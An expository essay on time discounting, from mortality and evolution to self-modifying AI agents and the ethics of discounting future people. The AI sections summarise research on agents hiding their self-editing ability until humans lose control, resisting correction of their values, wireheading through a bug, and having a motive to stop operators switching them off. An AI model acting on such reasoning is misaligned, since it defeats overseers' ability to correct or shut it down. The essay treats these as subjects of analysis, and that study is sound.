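If mortality is 5% a year and the population is stable, delaying a birth by a year is worthwhile only if it raises the expected number of offspring by more than 5.3%. The doubtful agent would accept this trade-off. If the population also grows by 2% a year, the increase must exceed 7.4%, because the parent's lineage falls behind everyone else's during the delay.

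A change in mortality doesn't necessarily change the discount rate, because survival and growth enter the equation only as the ratio S/φ. If survival falls and people keep the same pattern of reproduction, growth falls by the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change. To calculate the discount rate from mortality, we also need to know how fast the population grew.

Robson and Samuelson take average growth over the two million years of human evolution to be about zero, so the predicted rate is the mortality rate. They cite estimates, based on modern hunter-gatherers, that mortality ranged from 1% a year for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds. Estimates of time preference for people today go as high as 12% to 20%.

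Other evolutionary arguments also produce low discount rates. *Optimal Lifetime Utility When Time Preference Depends on Survival Probabilities* (Acharya and Balvers, 2001) describes a 1994 calculation by Alan Rogers that uses population growth, generation length and the fact that a parent and child share half their genes. If a benefit to someone a generation later counts half as much, and a generation lasts 30 years, the rate is about 2.3% a year before adding population growth. Rogers's own figure was a little under 3%.

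Acharya and Balvers themselves suppose that people act as if to live as long as possible, and that consumption helps by lowering the hazard rate. (The hazard therefore depends on what the agent does, which the proof that impatience and doubt are equivalent ruled out.) A little more consumption at time t then has a benefit equal to

(reduction in the hazard rate) × S(t) × L(t),

where L(t) is the expected remaining lifetime of someone alive at t. Suppose that consumption reduces the hazard rate by the same amount at every age. S(t) falls at the hazard rate, h. L(t) changes at a proportional rate of h − 1/L, because each moment uses up some of the remaining time but also removes the chance of having died in that moment. When we combine the two, h cancels and the benefit falls at a rate of 1/L.

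The discount rate is therefore one divided by the remaining life expectancy. This equals the hazard rate if the hazard is constant, but is higher than the current hazard rate if the hazard rises with age, because life expectancy also depends on later dangers. Acharya and Balvers assume that a hunter-gatherer who survived early childhood could expect to live another 30 to 35 years, which gives a discount rate of about 3% a year.

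### Disasters that strike everyone

Robson and Samuelson attribute the gap between 4% and 12% to shared dangers. A famine or an epidemic raises everyone's risk at once, which slows long-run population growth more than the same number of separate deaths would. Growth multiplies from year to year, so a year in which half the population survives cancels a year in which it doubles, even though the two growth factors, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25.

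Suppose that mortality is 2% in 99 years out of 100, and that in the remaining year a disaster kills 90% of people of every age. For the population to be stable in the long run, it has to grow by about 2.3% in each ordinary year. Someone who delays a birth by an ordinary year therefore has a 2% chance of dying first, and the child will make up a share of the population that is about 2.3% smaller. Selection favours a discount rate of about 4.3%, although average mortality, including the disasters, is only 2.9%. The disaster itself doesn't favour early or late births, since it kills the same share of the children already born as of the parents who waited.

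This narrows the gap, but closing it would take an extraordinary history of disasters. With the same 2% mortality in ordinary years, a discount rate of 12% would require a disaster that kills 90% of the population about every 25 years. Milder, more frequent disasters could have the same effect if they reduced growth by as much overall.

If shared dangers affect some ages more than others, the favoured discount rate can also fall over a person's life. Robson and Samuelson point out that this doesn't produce changes of mind, because the rate depends on the person's age rather than on the length of the delay. A person planning at 30 would already take into account that they will be more patient at 50. The preferences in Acharya and Balvers's model are also time-consistent. So neither model explains why someone would plan to work on Wednesday and then put it off when Wednesday comes.

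If this kind of selection did shape human preferences, danger caused our discounting, but we discount as the impatient agent does. Someone with an inherited rate of 3% would keep it after moving somewhere perfectly safe. The children in the marshmallow experiments changed their behaviour within minutes of meeting an unreliable adult, so a fixed rate can't fully explain their choices. But people could still have an inherited rate alongside such short-term responses, and none of the experiments would detect it.

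### Shorter lives and higher rates

If people discount because they may die, those with shorter lives should discount more. The American studies that Bommier cites fit this prediction, and Acharya and Balvers add others. Leigh found in 1986 that African Americans had a higher discount rate than others with similar incomes, and Cropper and colleagues confirmed it in 1994. Viscusi and Moore found higher rates in households with lower earning potential. Lawrance found that rates were three to five percentage points higher in poorer households than in wealthier ones.

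Acharya and Balvers's formula lets us check whether the size of the effect is plausible. Someone with 40 years left should discount at 2.5% a year, and someone with 35 years left at about 2.9%. A five-year difference in life expectancy therefore explains a difference in discount rates of less than half a percentage point. A difference of three percentage points would require a poor person to expect only 18 more years of life when a rich person of the same age expects 40.

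These comparisons don't show that the poor greatly underestimate how long they will live, though they may. The comparisons also can't separate belief from taste, since poorer people may need money more urgently or have grown up among people who broke promises. The cause could also run in the other direction, because impatient people save less and take less care of their health. Acharya and Balvers suggest that poverty and impatience may reinforce each other. In their model, a poorer person can expect a shorter life, so they consume more of what they have now, which makes them poorer still.

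### How much doubt could explain

The risk of death is too small to explain most of the discounting that economists measure. In Milevsky's illustration, that risk is only 0.8% a year at 65 and lower for younger adults. Even if people have inherited a discount rate suited to their ancestors' mortality, that explains at most about 4 percentage points of a discount rate of 12% to 20%, unless shared disasters were very severe.

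Doubt about whether someone will keep a promise could explain far more of the discounting over short delays than over long ones. A 2% chance that a payment due in four weeks will fall through is enough to produce a discount rate of 30% a year. The same 2% chance for a pension due in 20 years would add only 0.1 percentage points a year. Distrust may therefore account for much of the discounting in a brief experiment with an unfamiliar payer, but almost none of a worker's failure to save for retirement. A worker who expects the government to cut pensions has a different and perhaps much larger doubt, but it would normally be a reason to save more, because the worker would still be alive and have less to live on.

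The evidence for diminishing impatience differs between money and work. Reddinger cites a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of 28 studies that used methods like Andreoni and Sprenger's. It found no present bias for money but some for work, with an average present-bias factor between 0.90 and 0.99. The result for money is what we would expect if the strong present bias in older studies came from suspicion of experimenters, which careful payment methods should reduce. But it could also arise because people can borrow or use savings to spend when they like, so they have little reason to care about the exact date of a small payment.

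Present bias for work is harder to attribute to doubt, because people are almost certain that they will have to do the work they put off. Either time preference or doubt could still explain the high discount rates for money. Experimenters could measure the role of doubt by asking people for the percentage chance that each payment will arrive, then seeing how their choices change when a bank guarantees the payments.

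## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep its discounting?

People can do little to change how much they care about the future, but a computer program may be able to edit its own code. What it would do to its discounting depends on whether the discounting is part of its utility function or its beliefs.

The impatient agent's discounting is part of its utility function. In the earlier example, it planned to take 100 units in year ten rather than 104 in year eleven. If it raised its discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99, it would wait for the 104 when the time came, which is worse by its present standards. If it became less patient, it might turn down 106 in year eleven, which it now thinks is worth the wait. An exponential discounter therefore has no reason to change its rate.

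The agent does have a reason to stop anything else from changing its discount rate. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) gives the example of choosing between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.75 prefers the 100 at every step. If the factor will instead rise above 0.91 by step 3, the agent will take the 110, so at the start it would want to prevent the rise.

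### Replacing "now" with a date

Strotz proved that an agent will sometimes abandon its plans if its weights depend only on the delay and aren't exponential. Such an agent would gain by editing itself. In an example Carl Shulman gave in 2008, an agent at any time gives full weight to benefits within the next year, half weight to those between one and 100 years away, and none to anything later.

Suppose that in year 50 this agent can take 100 units at once or 150 units two years later. In year 0, it gives both options half weight, so it values them at 50 and 75 and plans to wait. In year 50, it gives the 100 full weight and the 150 still only half, so it takes the 100. By the standards of year 0, that choice is worth 25 units less than waiting.

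The agent can avoid this by replacing t in its code with a constant, the date of the edit. Its weights are then fixed to calendar dates, with full weight for the first year, half weight up to year 100 and none after that. In year 50 it gives both options half weight and waits for the 150. The edit has no drawback by the agent's year 0 preferences, because the old and new weights are identical on that day. The agent also has a reason not to delay, since an edit in year 10 would preserve its year 10 preferences instead.

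The edited agent would eventually behave oddly. In year 99 it would use up everything it owned, and after year 100 it wouldn't care what happened. The unedited agent never reaches that point, because its 100-year horizon moves forward with it. But in year 0 the agent doesn't object to this, because it already gives no weight to anything after year 100.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a general result that covers this edit. They let an agent's weights depend on its age as well as on the date of the reward. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives at age k to a reward at date t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a constant αₖ such that

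dₖ(t) = αₖd₁(t) for every date t from k onwards.

The agent may scale its original weights up or down as it ages, but it can't change their ratios. If it is initially indifferent between two rewards at different dates, it will stop being indifferent when the ratio of those dates' weights changes. With a slight change to one of the rewards, it would prefer one at the start and the other later. So every consistent way of discounting is a list of weights attached to dates. Exponential discounting is the special case in which the list looks the same from every date, apart from its scale.

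Without such a list, an agent can do extremely badly. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop once and collect a reward of ½ at step 1, ⅔ at step 2, ¾ at step 3 and so on. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. At every step it prefers to wait for the slightly better reward at the next, so it waits forever and gets nothing. If it fixed its weights at step 1, it would stop at step 2 with ⅔. The impatient agent, with a factor of 0.95 per step, would stop at step 4 with 0.8. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, so small inconsistencies such as rounding errors do little harm.

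Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply the fixed-date edit to a hyperbolic discounter. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking.) Their agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it plans to wait until Wednesday for 30 units, but on Tuesday it takes 16 instead. To prevent this, the agent can change its weights to

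1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, exactly as on Monday, and the agent waits.

As m grows, the edited agent becomes more patient. On the day of the edit, a one-day wait halves a reward's weight, but 99 days later the same wait reduces it by only about 1%. In Sozou's model, an agent with no time preference that is learning about an unknown hazard becomes more patient at the same rate. With k = 1 per day, its chance of surviving another t days after m safe days is (1 + m)/(1 + m + t), which is proportional to the edited agent's weights. The two agents would make the same choices between dated rewards unless they got evidence about the hazard beyond their own survival.

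The edit also requires a reliable clock. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that, under relativity, less time passes for an agent that travels close to the speed of light or spends time near a black hole. If the agent sent a copy of itself to another solar system, the copy would come back with a smaller m and might want different trade-offs. An agent that disliked the limits set by its earlier self could use travel to change how much time passed for it.

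### Bargaining between selves

A common complaint in 2008 was that any discounting other than exponential makes an agent fight its future selves. For example, in 2008 the agent pays a dollar to get option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010, and in 2009 it pays another dollar to switch back to B. The researcher Wei Dai replied that having different goals doesn't force successive selves to fight, any more than it forces two people to. If the 2008 self foresees that its successor will undo the change, it can keep its dollar. The two selves could also strike a bargain, or use a commitment that a third party enforces.

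Lattimore and Hutter work out a version of this with game theory, treating the agent at each step as a separate player who controls one action. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as in the model of Anna and Ben's negotiation, and prove that at least one always exists in their setting. In the example of endless delay, one equilibrium is to stop at any even-numbered step and wait at any odd-numbered one. The self at step 2 stops because it knows that the self at step 3 would wait, and it doesn't care about a reward as far off as step 4. The agent gets ⅔, as it would by editing itself. But stopping at odd-numbered steps and waiting at even-numbered ones is also an equilibrium, and it yields only ½. The first self might be able to pick the better equilibrium by moving first, though Lattimore and Hutter say the problem of how players settle on an equilibrium is surprisingly neglected.

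Foreseeing one's later choices isn't always as good as controlling them. In another of their examples, the first self weights rewards at three successive steps by 2, 1 and 2, while the second self weights the last two by 3 and 1. The first self can take the top row of the table, or continue and let the second self choose between the other two rows.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
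|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice left |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A first self that expects the second to share its preferences goes on and ends up with 5. One that predicts the second self's choice takes the 8. One that can rewrite the second self gets 9. A bargain could also get the 9, but only if the first self could offer the second something it valued at more than 3 units. Wei Dai's reply shows that an inconsistent agent needn't waste its money fighting itself, but it still has a reason to edit itself if it can.

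### When an agent protects its goals

So far, the agent has judged each edit by its present preferences. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will generally try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this holds only if the agent anticipates how an edit would change its later actions and judges the resulting future by its current utility function.

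In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. That policy could suit a different discount factor, but the agent's utility is always the exponentially discounted sum with its original factor. They prove that if the agent starts out choosing optimally and meets both conditions, every policy it switches to will also be optimal by the original standard, for the situations it actually reaches.

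An agent that fails the first condition doesn't see that edits have consequences, so it may damage itself by accident. An agent that fails the second judges each future by the utility function it would have by then. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score, which leaves it no reason to win at chess. An agent of this kind might also raise its discount factor, making itself more patient, just to get a higher number. One unit a year forever is worth 20 with a factor of 0.95 and 100 with a factor of 0.99.

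An agent that would gain from the fixed-date edit may still not make it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest several reasons besides the problem with clocks. Its creators may have blocked such edits, or its utility function may penalize self-editing. The agent might instead control its successor by leaving it less intelligent or less well informed, so that the successor does better by following instructions. It might hide its ability to edit itself until humans can no longer control it. It might also have more urgent things to do, because the universe is expanding and a delay of a few nanoseconds would put some resources permanently out of reach.

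Related work concerns which properties an agent passes on to its successors in general. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory. Roughly, such an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any evidence. Its successors then judge plans from the same standpoint, much as they do after a fixed-date edit.

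### A hazard that evidence can revise

The doubtful agent's utility function weights all years equally, and by the same reasoning the agent will want to keep it that way. Its discounting comes from its beliefs, so it passes on a set of probabilities and a rule for updating them to the next version of itself.

Suppose the agent gives odds of 999 to 1 that the hazard is 5% a year rather than 0.1%. A year without disruption has a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.999 in the second, so each uneventful year multiplies the odds for the lower hazard by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. Over 200 years this compounds to a factor of about 23,000.

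| Uneventful years | Odds | Expected hazard for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 for 5% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 6.5 to 1 for 5% | 4.3% |
| 150 | 1.9 to 1 for 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 23 to 1 for 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 300 | About 3,600 to 1 for 0.1% | 0.1% |

In year 0 the agent would still take 100 units over 104 a year later. In year 200 it values the 104 at 103.7, so it waits. Its code and utility function haven't changed, but it has almost stopped discounting.

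The agent wouldn't want to freeze its belief at 5% when it rewrites itself. It knows in year 0 that if it reaches year 200, the hazard is probably low. A successor that still assumed 5% would take the 100 in the futures where waiting is better. A Bayesian agent therefore wants its successors to keep learning, just as it wants them to keep its utility function, because both lead to better choices by its present standards.

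An agent that is certain the hazard is 5% a year will never revise that estimate. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200 years is only about one in 28,500, but an agent that gives every other hazard rate a probability of zero has to attribute its survival to luck. It will go on discounting at 5% for as long as it lasts. A designer who writes the hazard into the program as a fixed number will get this kind of agent.

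### Missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a belief of this kind in AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI's inventor hadn't designed the model to include death. The agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks actions with the highest expected reward. Its probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1.

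Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that no observation will come, meaning the agent is dead. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the agent has a 5% chance of dying at that step. They prove that replacing the missing 5% with a 5% chance of entering a permanent state with zero reward leaves the value of every policy unchanged. AIXI can therefore act like the doubtful agent without an explicit description of death.

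This makes the zero point of the reward scale important. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death. If they run from −1 to 0, death is the best outcome, and the agent will seek it. With negative rewards, the doubtful agent would likewise avoid the safety device, because a life that yields −1 a year is worth −20 with a 5% hazard and −25 with a 4% hazard. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they accept that a suicidal agent is dangerous too.

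They also show that AIXI grows more confident of its safety the longer it survives, even if the danger is real. For any risky environment, AIXI also considers a safe one that makes the same predictions about what happens if it survives, but gives no chance of death. Surviving a risky step always favours the safe version. Only death would favour the risky one, and the agent can't learn from its own death. AIXI's estimated chance of death falls to zero for the actions it actually takes, but it may still believe that something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

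This is probably not a flaw in Bayesian reasoning. Using the numbers from the earlier example, imagine a million agents, of which 999,000 face a 5% annual hazard and 1,000 face a 0.1% annual hazard, in line with the prior odds. After 200 years, about 35 of the first group and 819 of the second are still alive. All of them think the lower hazard is much more likely, and 819 of the 854 are right. The other 35 can't tell from survival alone that they have been lucky. They would need different evidence, such as near misses or the fate of similar agents. AIXI can't use such evidence to choose between the risky environment and its safe twin, because the two differ only in whether the agent itself survives.

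### Which discounting lasts?

If designers give an agent a discount factor of 0.95 and later decide that 0.99 would have been better, the agent's wish to preserve its goals works against them. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which meets their conditions will resist changes to a badly chosen utility function, and may even turn off a process meant to teach it better values. Telling the agent that the future is safe won't help, because it already believes that. Designers could instead compensate the agent in utility for accepting the change, as *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* proposes for an agent that gives too much weight to the past.

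A mistaken hazard rate is easier to correct, because an agent that wants good results by its own standards also wants accurate beliefs. The designers can show it records of similar machines, or just wait. But this is a drawback if they wanted the agent to stay short-sighted. In the example above, most of the discounting is gone by year 200, and good evidence could remove it much sooner.

The two designs also give agents different motives. The doubtful agent will try to reduce the hazard, as its interest in the safety device showed. If the danger is imaginary, the effort is wasted. If the agent thinks the danger is its operators switching it off, it has a reason to stop them. An agent that is impatient but certain of its survival has no such motive.

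The impatient agent is more dangerous to people in the distant future. Its weight for year 400 is about 1.2 billionths, so it would cause a loss of a million units in that year for a gain of 0.002 units today. An agent whose planning stops after 1,000 years is a more extreme case, since it might be willing to make the galaxy explode in year 1,001. One reply is that people in year 999 wouldn't want to live in a doomed galaxy, so an agent that cares about their wishes would prevent the explosion. This reply works only if those people know about the danger and mind it.

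The doubtful agent gives year 400 the same tiny weight for as long as it believes in the 5% hazard, provided disruption would end everything it cares about. If the hazard threatens only the agent, and the agent cares about people who would outlive it, the agent has no reason to discount harm to them at that rate.

### Tyler and Perplexed on built-in discounting

An agent's designer might want some discounting in its utility function even if the agent's beliefs already account for every hazard. Tim Tyler and a pseudonymous writer called Perplexed argued about this online in 2010.

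Tyler thought that most discounting is a practical response to the difficulty of predicting and influencing the future. He gave the example of a chess program whose limited computing power lets it search only so many moves ahead. It may promote a pawn early because its search doesn't reach the benefit of waiting. With more computing power, it searches further and plays better. But if its designer had written the short horizon into its goals, it would keep that horizon through every upgrade. Tyler concluded that a machine that doesn't age and rarely faces destruction should discount very little in its ultimate values.

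Perplexed replied that this confuses what an agent can predict with what it cares about. Winning a chess game in 50 moves is as good as winning it in five, so there is nothing to discount. An agent has to know how much it cares about the future before it can decide how far ahead to look. If it runs short of computing power, it can use a rougher method and still look just as far ahead.

To show why an agent needs some discounting, Perplexed described a man who plans to play go in a coffee shop forever. He gains one unit for each win and loses one for each defeat. If he plays slowly, he plays one game an hour and wins 70% of them, for an average gain of 0.4 units an hour. If he plays fast, he plays three games an hour and wins 60%, for a gain of 0.6. Both totals are infinite, but he can still choose by comparing the hourly rates.

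That method fails when a professional offers him lessons. For each lesson, he gives up 50 units and a week of play, and 1% of his defeats turn into wins. Without discounting, a permanent improvement always outweighs a one-off loss, so he takes lessons forever and never plays again. Suppose instead he has the impatient agent's yearly discount factor of 0.95 and would play fast games for 50 hours a week. He should then take lessons for about 190 weeks, until he would lose only 6% of his games, and spend the rest of his life playing.

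This is a good argument for discounting, but it doesn't show that the discounting must be in the player's utility function. As Perplexed acknowledged, a 5% yearly chance of death has the same effect, so a player who believed he faced that risk would take the same number of lessons. Tyler could allow for a small chance of death and get a finite answer without any time preference. Someone who wants even a player who is certain he will live forever to choose sensibly needs either time preference or some other way of comparing infinite totals.

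Tyler proposed a test for telling the two kinds of discounting apart. If an agent switches to a safer life and its discount rate falls, its discounting was practical; if the rate stays the same, the discounting was part of its basic preferences. One objection was that any rational agent will respond to a change in risk, even one with a time preference. Tyler then suggested working out how much discounting the agent's risks and uncertainty would produce, and treating any difference from its actual discounting as time preference. That would work only if we knew what the agent believed.

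Their positions were closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Tyler accepted that an agent could have time preference in its basic goals, and Perplexed said that practical considerations don't belong in those goals. Tyler's point about upgrades is still a strong one for designers. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, discounting that comes from poor forecasts shrinks as the forecasts improve. A designer who copied that discounting into the agent's utility function would make it permanent.

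### When the agent makes mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak drop this assumption and find that a low discount factor then makes self-modification more dangerous.

They consider an agent whose choice at the start falls short of the best possible expected utility by at most ε. It can gain between 0 and 1 unit at each step, so the most it can ever lose is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that after editing itself, it will do worse than it could by δ units from step t onwards, as measured at step t. At the start, that loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ, and this can't be more than ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as

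min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially with t, and faster when γ is lower. For example, let the agent's error at the start be at most 0.1% of the maximum total.

| Discount factor | Step at which the worst case reaches a total loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67 |
| 0.95 | 136 |
| 0.99 | 689 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, everything from step 136 onwards makes up less than 0.1% of the agent's discounted total at the start. An agent that overlooks differences of that size might rewrite itself as a program that works perfectly for 135 steps and then does nothing. With a factor of 0.99, it would notice such an early failure.

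Other imperfections don't build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider perfect optimisers with slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factors. With γ = 0.95, an error of up to 0.01 in each step's utility lowers such an agent's total discounted utility by at most 0.4 out of a possible 20. An error of one percentage point in its probabilities lowers it by at most 6.4. These limits are the same at step 500 as at step 1, because the agent sees no benefit in becoming worse by its own standards. So an agent with too low a discount factor is short-sighted, but it won't make itself more short-sighted over time.

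These are worst cases for an agent that can make any edit at any time and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that errors have a strict upper limit, whereas a real program might occasionally make a large one.

How much the damage matters depends on why the agent discounts. If the discount factor reflects what its designers care about, a collapse at step 136 hardly matters to them. If the factor is an accurate survival probability, the collapse is serious for an agent that gets that far, but only about one in a thousand will. If the designers chose 0.95 only to make planning easier and expect the agent to run for thousands of steps, the collapse could destroy nearly all the value they built it to produce.

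## Once the risk has been counted, is there any reason left to prefer sooner?

The impatient agent doesn't want to change its discount factor, but that doesn't show the factor is reasonable. Many philosophers think nobody should discount future utility any further once they have allowed for the chance that it won't come. On this view, the doubtful agent is sensible and the impatient agent is mistaken, even though they make the same choices.

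### The case for impartiality

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender describes a formula that the economist W. S. Jevons gave in 1871. Under this formula, a person who wants to get the most from a stock of goods should spread it out so that the product vpq is the same at every date, where v is the benefit of a little more, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the factor the person multiplies it by for being later. Jevons thought that someone with perfect good sense would take account of p but set q to 1, so that delay alone would not reduce the value of a benefit.

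The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, "if only I could be equally sure" of them. John Rawls later agreed that timing alone is not a reason for something to matter more. Ramsey called discounting ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination.

The argument has more force when different people bear the costs and get the benefits. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the apparent discounting that comes from inflation, other investments, or catastrophes that may destroy resources and people, but not discounting in a person's pure preferences. He thought it was discrimination to say that clean water for a poor family is 5% more important this year than for a similar family next year. That rate would imply that we should save one person from torture today even if 168 people are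 tortured a century later as a result.

The doubtful agent would make the same choice, but only because it thinks there is a 99.4% chance that disruption will come first and nobody will be there to suffer. If it believed, as the impatient agent does, that the 168 people will exist, it would refuse.

The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that a discount rate for time misstates our beliefs, because it implies that remote harms are less important when we only think they are less likely. According to *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that it is therefore wrong to discount for time rather than for probability.

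### Caring less about a later self

Parfit thought people could reasonably discount their own later years. He argued that people have a special reason to care about their future selves partly because their memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits carry over. Fewer of these carry over to a more distant self, so it can be rational to care less about that self. This discount depends on psychological change rather than the date itself, so it isn't quite time preference, and someone whose mind never changed would have no reason to discount. It also differs from discounting for the risk of death, because it remains even when the person is certain to be alive.

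Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that this reason supports only a kind of discounting that a trader could exploit. The problem arises because some connections last longer than others. Suppose that each day Alice loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits, and that she gives the two equal weight. These rates are unrealistically fast, to keep the numbers simple. The share of her present self that survives is 65% after one day, 44.5% after two and 31.9% after three. For Alice, a unit of well-being in two days is therefore worth 68% of a unit in one day, but a unit in three days is worth 72% of a unit in two.

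Suppose Alice expects 120 units on Wednesday and 120 on Thursday. On Monday, a trader offers her 100 more units on Thursday for 70 of her Wednesday units. She accepts, because she values each Thursday unit at 72% of a Wednesday unit. By Tuesday she values it at only 68%, so she trades 101 Thursday units for 69.5 Wednesday units. She ends up with 119.5 units on Wednesday and 119 on Thursday, less on both days than if she had refused both trades. Foreseeing the second offer wouldn't help her, because she would still accept both.

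A trader can't use this method to exploit an agent that doesn't know its hazard rate, because surviving makes that agent more patient. But Alice wakes up on Tuesday with new memories as fragile as Monday's were, and she discounts as steeply as before.

Parfit also thought it matters whether an unbroken chain of strong connections links a person to their later self. Ahmed shows that giving this chain a fixed weight doesn't help, because the chain then acts like a connection that never fades while the others do. If Alice instead discounts by the probability that the chain will break, she may well discount exponentially. But then she is a doubtful agent, and would stop discounting if she were sure the chain would hold. She could also avoid the losses by becoming more patient every day, but it is hard to see why having lived longer should make her care more about next week.

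A defender of Parfit could point out that real people don't know how fast their connections fade, and might assume that the total falls at a constant rate. Ahmed replies that a standard of rationality should also work for people who know more. Alice only needs to know that some connections outlast others. Parfit's reason would still support exponential discounting in someone whose connections all faded at the same rate, but probably nobody is like that.

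### Discounting other people's lives

Fading memories can't justify discounting the utility of people who haven't been born. The economist Robin Hanson argued instead from our choices. Many of the dead wanted future generations to remember and revere them, and we could still do that, but mostly we don't. Hanson concluded that we don't care much about our ancestors and that generations have conflicting aims. He suggested that generations make deals, in which we invest for our descendants and they agree to honour us.

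Neglecting the dead doesn't fit the impatient agent, whose weights make one person in 1600 worth more than a billion people today. It looks more like indifference to strangers than a preference for earlier dates. This behaviour also doesn't settle whether such preferences should count. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that they do count within one life, if morality is about satisfying preferences. A wish to have things sooner may be unreasonable, but so is caring whether the New York Knicks win, and on that view of morality both preferences count. A trade-off between generations involves different people, so no one person's preference can settle it.

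A generation might instead have a special relationship with those who come soon after it, as parents do with their children. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, calls this discounting for kinship. His δ is the rate of time preference, ρ. In a talk on the subject, he says that Kenneth Arrow may have been the first economist to raise the idea, and that Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, called it the only ethical argument for a positive rate with "some traction".

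Mogensen defends the appeal to partiality against Parfit's objections, and argues that its apparent limitations largely disappear when the global community decides as a whole. This is plausibly because the group making the decision then includes everyone alive. Partiality doesn't normally favour everyone alive now over everyone born later, since parents, for example, also favour their children over living strangers.

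Exponential discounting is still a poor model of partiality. We normally care about distant relatives at least as much as about strangers, and we give strangers some weight. The weight a partial agent gives to future people should therefore level off, while the weight an impatient agent gives them falls to about a billionth after 400 years.

Joseph Heath's *Climate Ethics* (2017) objects that a zero rate, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications. With no discounting and no risk, people alive today should give up nearly everything to make every later year very slightly better, for the same reason the go player would take lessons forever. A small hazard rate makes the gain finite, but with enough future people the gain could still be large enough to require enormous sacrifices.

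Mintz-Woo reports the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that if heavy demands justified discounting, rich people could also discount the needs of the poor today. Mintz-Woo replies that the rich could end extreme poverty at a minor cost, whereas giving future people's needs full weight could require everything we have. Even so, it seems better to limit directly how much anyone is morally required to sacrifice, because a discount rate high enough to protect us from huge sacrifices would also let us seriously harm future people for a trivial benefit.

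### Does rationality require exponential discounting?

Callender thinks that social scientists have been too quick to treat exponential discounting as the rational standard. He first builds the best case he can for it, using three conditions that Halevy set out in 2015:

- **Stationarity:** on any given day, a person's ranking of two dated rewards depends only on the rewards and the gap between them.
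- **Consistency:** the ranking doesn't change as the dates get closer.
- **Invariance:** the ranking doesn't depend on today's date, so a person facing the same offers in ten years' time would choose in the same way.

Any two of these conditions imply the third. Suppose someone prefers 100 now to 104 in a year. By invariance, in year ten they will prefer 100 immediately to 104 a year later. By consistency, they must already have that preference today. They therefore rank the near pair and the distant pair the same way, as stationarity requires. Together with standard axioms, stationarity implies exponential discounting.

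| Agent | Stationarity | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discount rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic taste | No | No | Yes |
| Unknown hazard rate | No | Yes | No |

Most experiments test only stationarity, but Callender cites a 2017 study by Janssens, Kramer and Swart that tested all three conditions by questioning people in rural Nigeria on two dates. About 43% of them were inconsistent, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. More people violated invariance than either of the other conditions. The people who were inconsistent without violating stationarity tended to be short of money after an unexpected fall in income, so they may have been responding sensibly to bad news.

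*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* tries to justify consistency and invariance with two philosophical principles. The first is that it shouldn't matter whether an event is past, present or future. A person's preferences then shouldn't change just because time has passed, which gives consistency. The second is that an event's date shouldn't matter, which gives invariance. Anyone who accepts both principles and the standard axioms must discount exponentially, though possibly at a rate of zero.

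The derivation allows a positive discount rate only because it lets the length of the gap between two rewards matter. Someone who would give something up to shorten the gap is not really neutral between earlier and later. The paper acknowledges that a stricter neutrality leads to a rate of zero. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then still prefer the red car if it came in a hundred years and the blue one came today. The paper adds that applying this principle would mean criticising a single preference, whereas economists usually follow David Hume and criticise only sets of preferences that conflict. So the argument may show what shape an impatient agent's discounting should have, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to discount.

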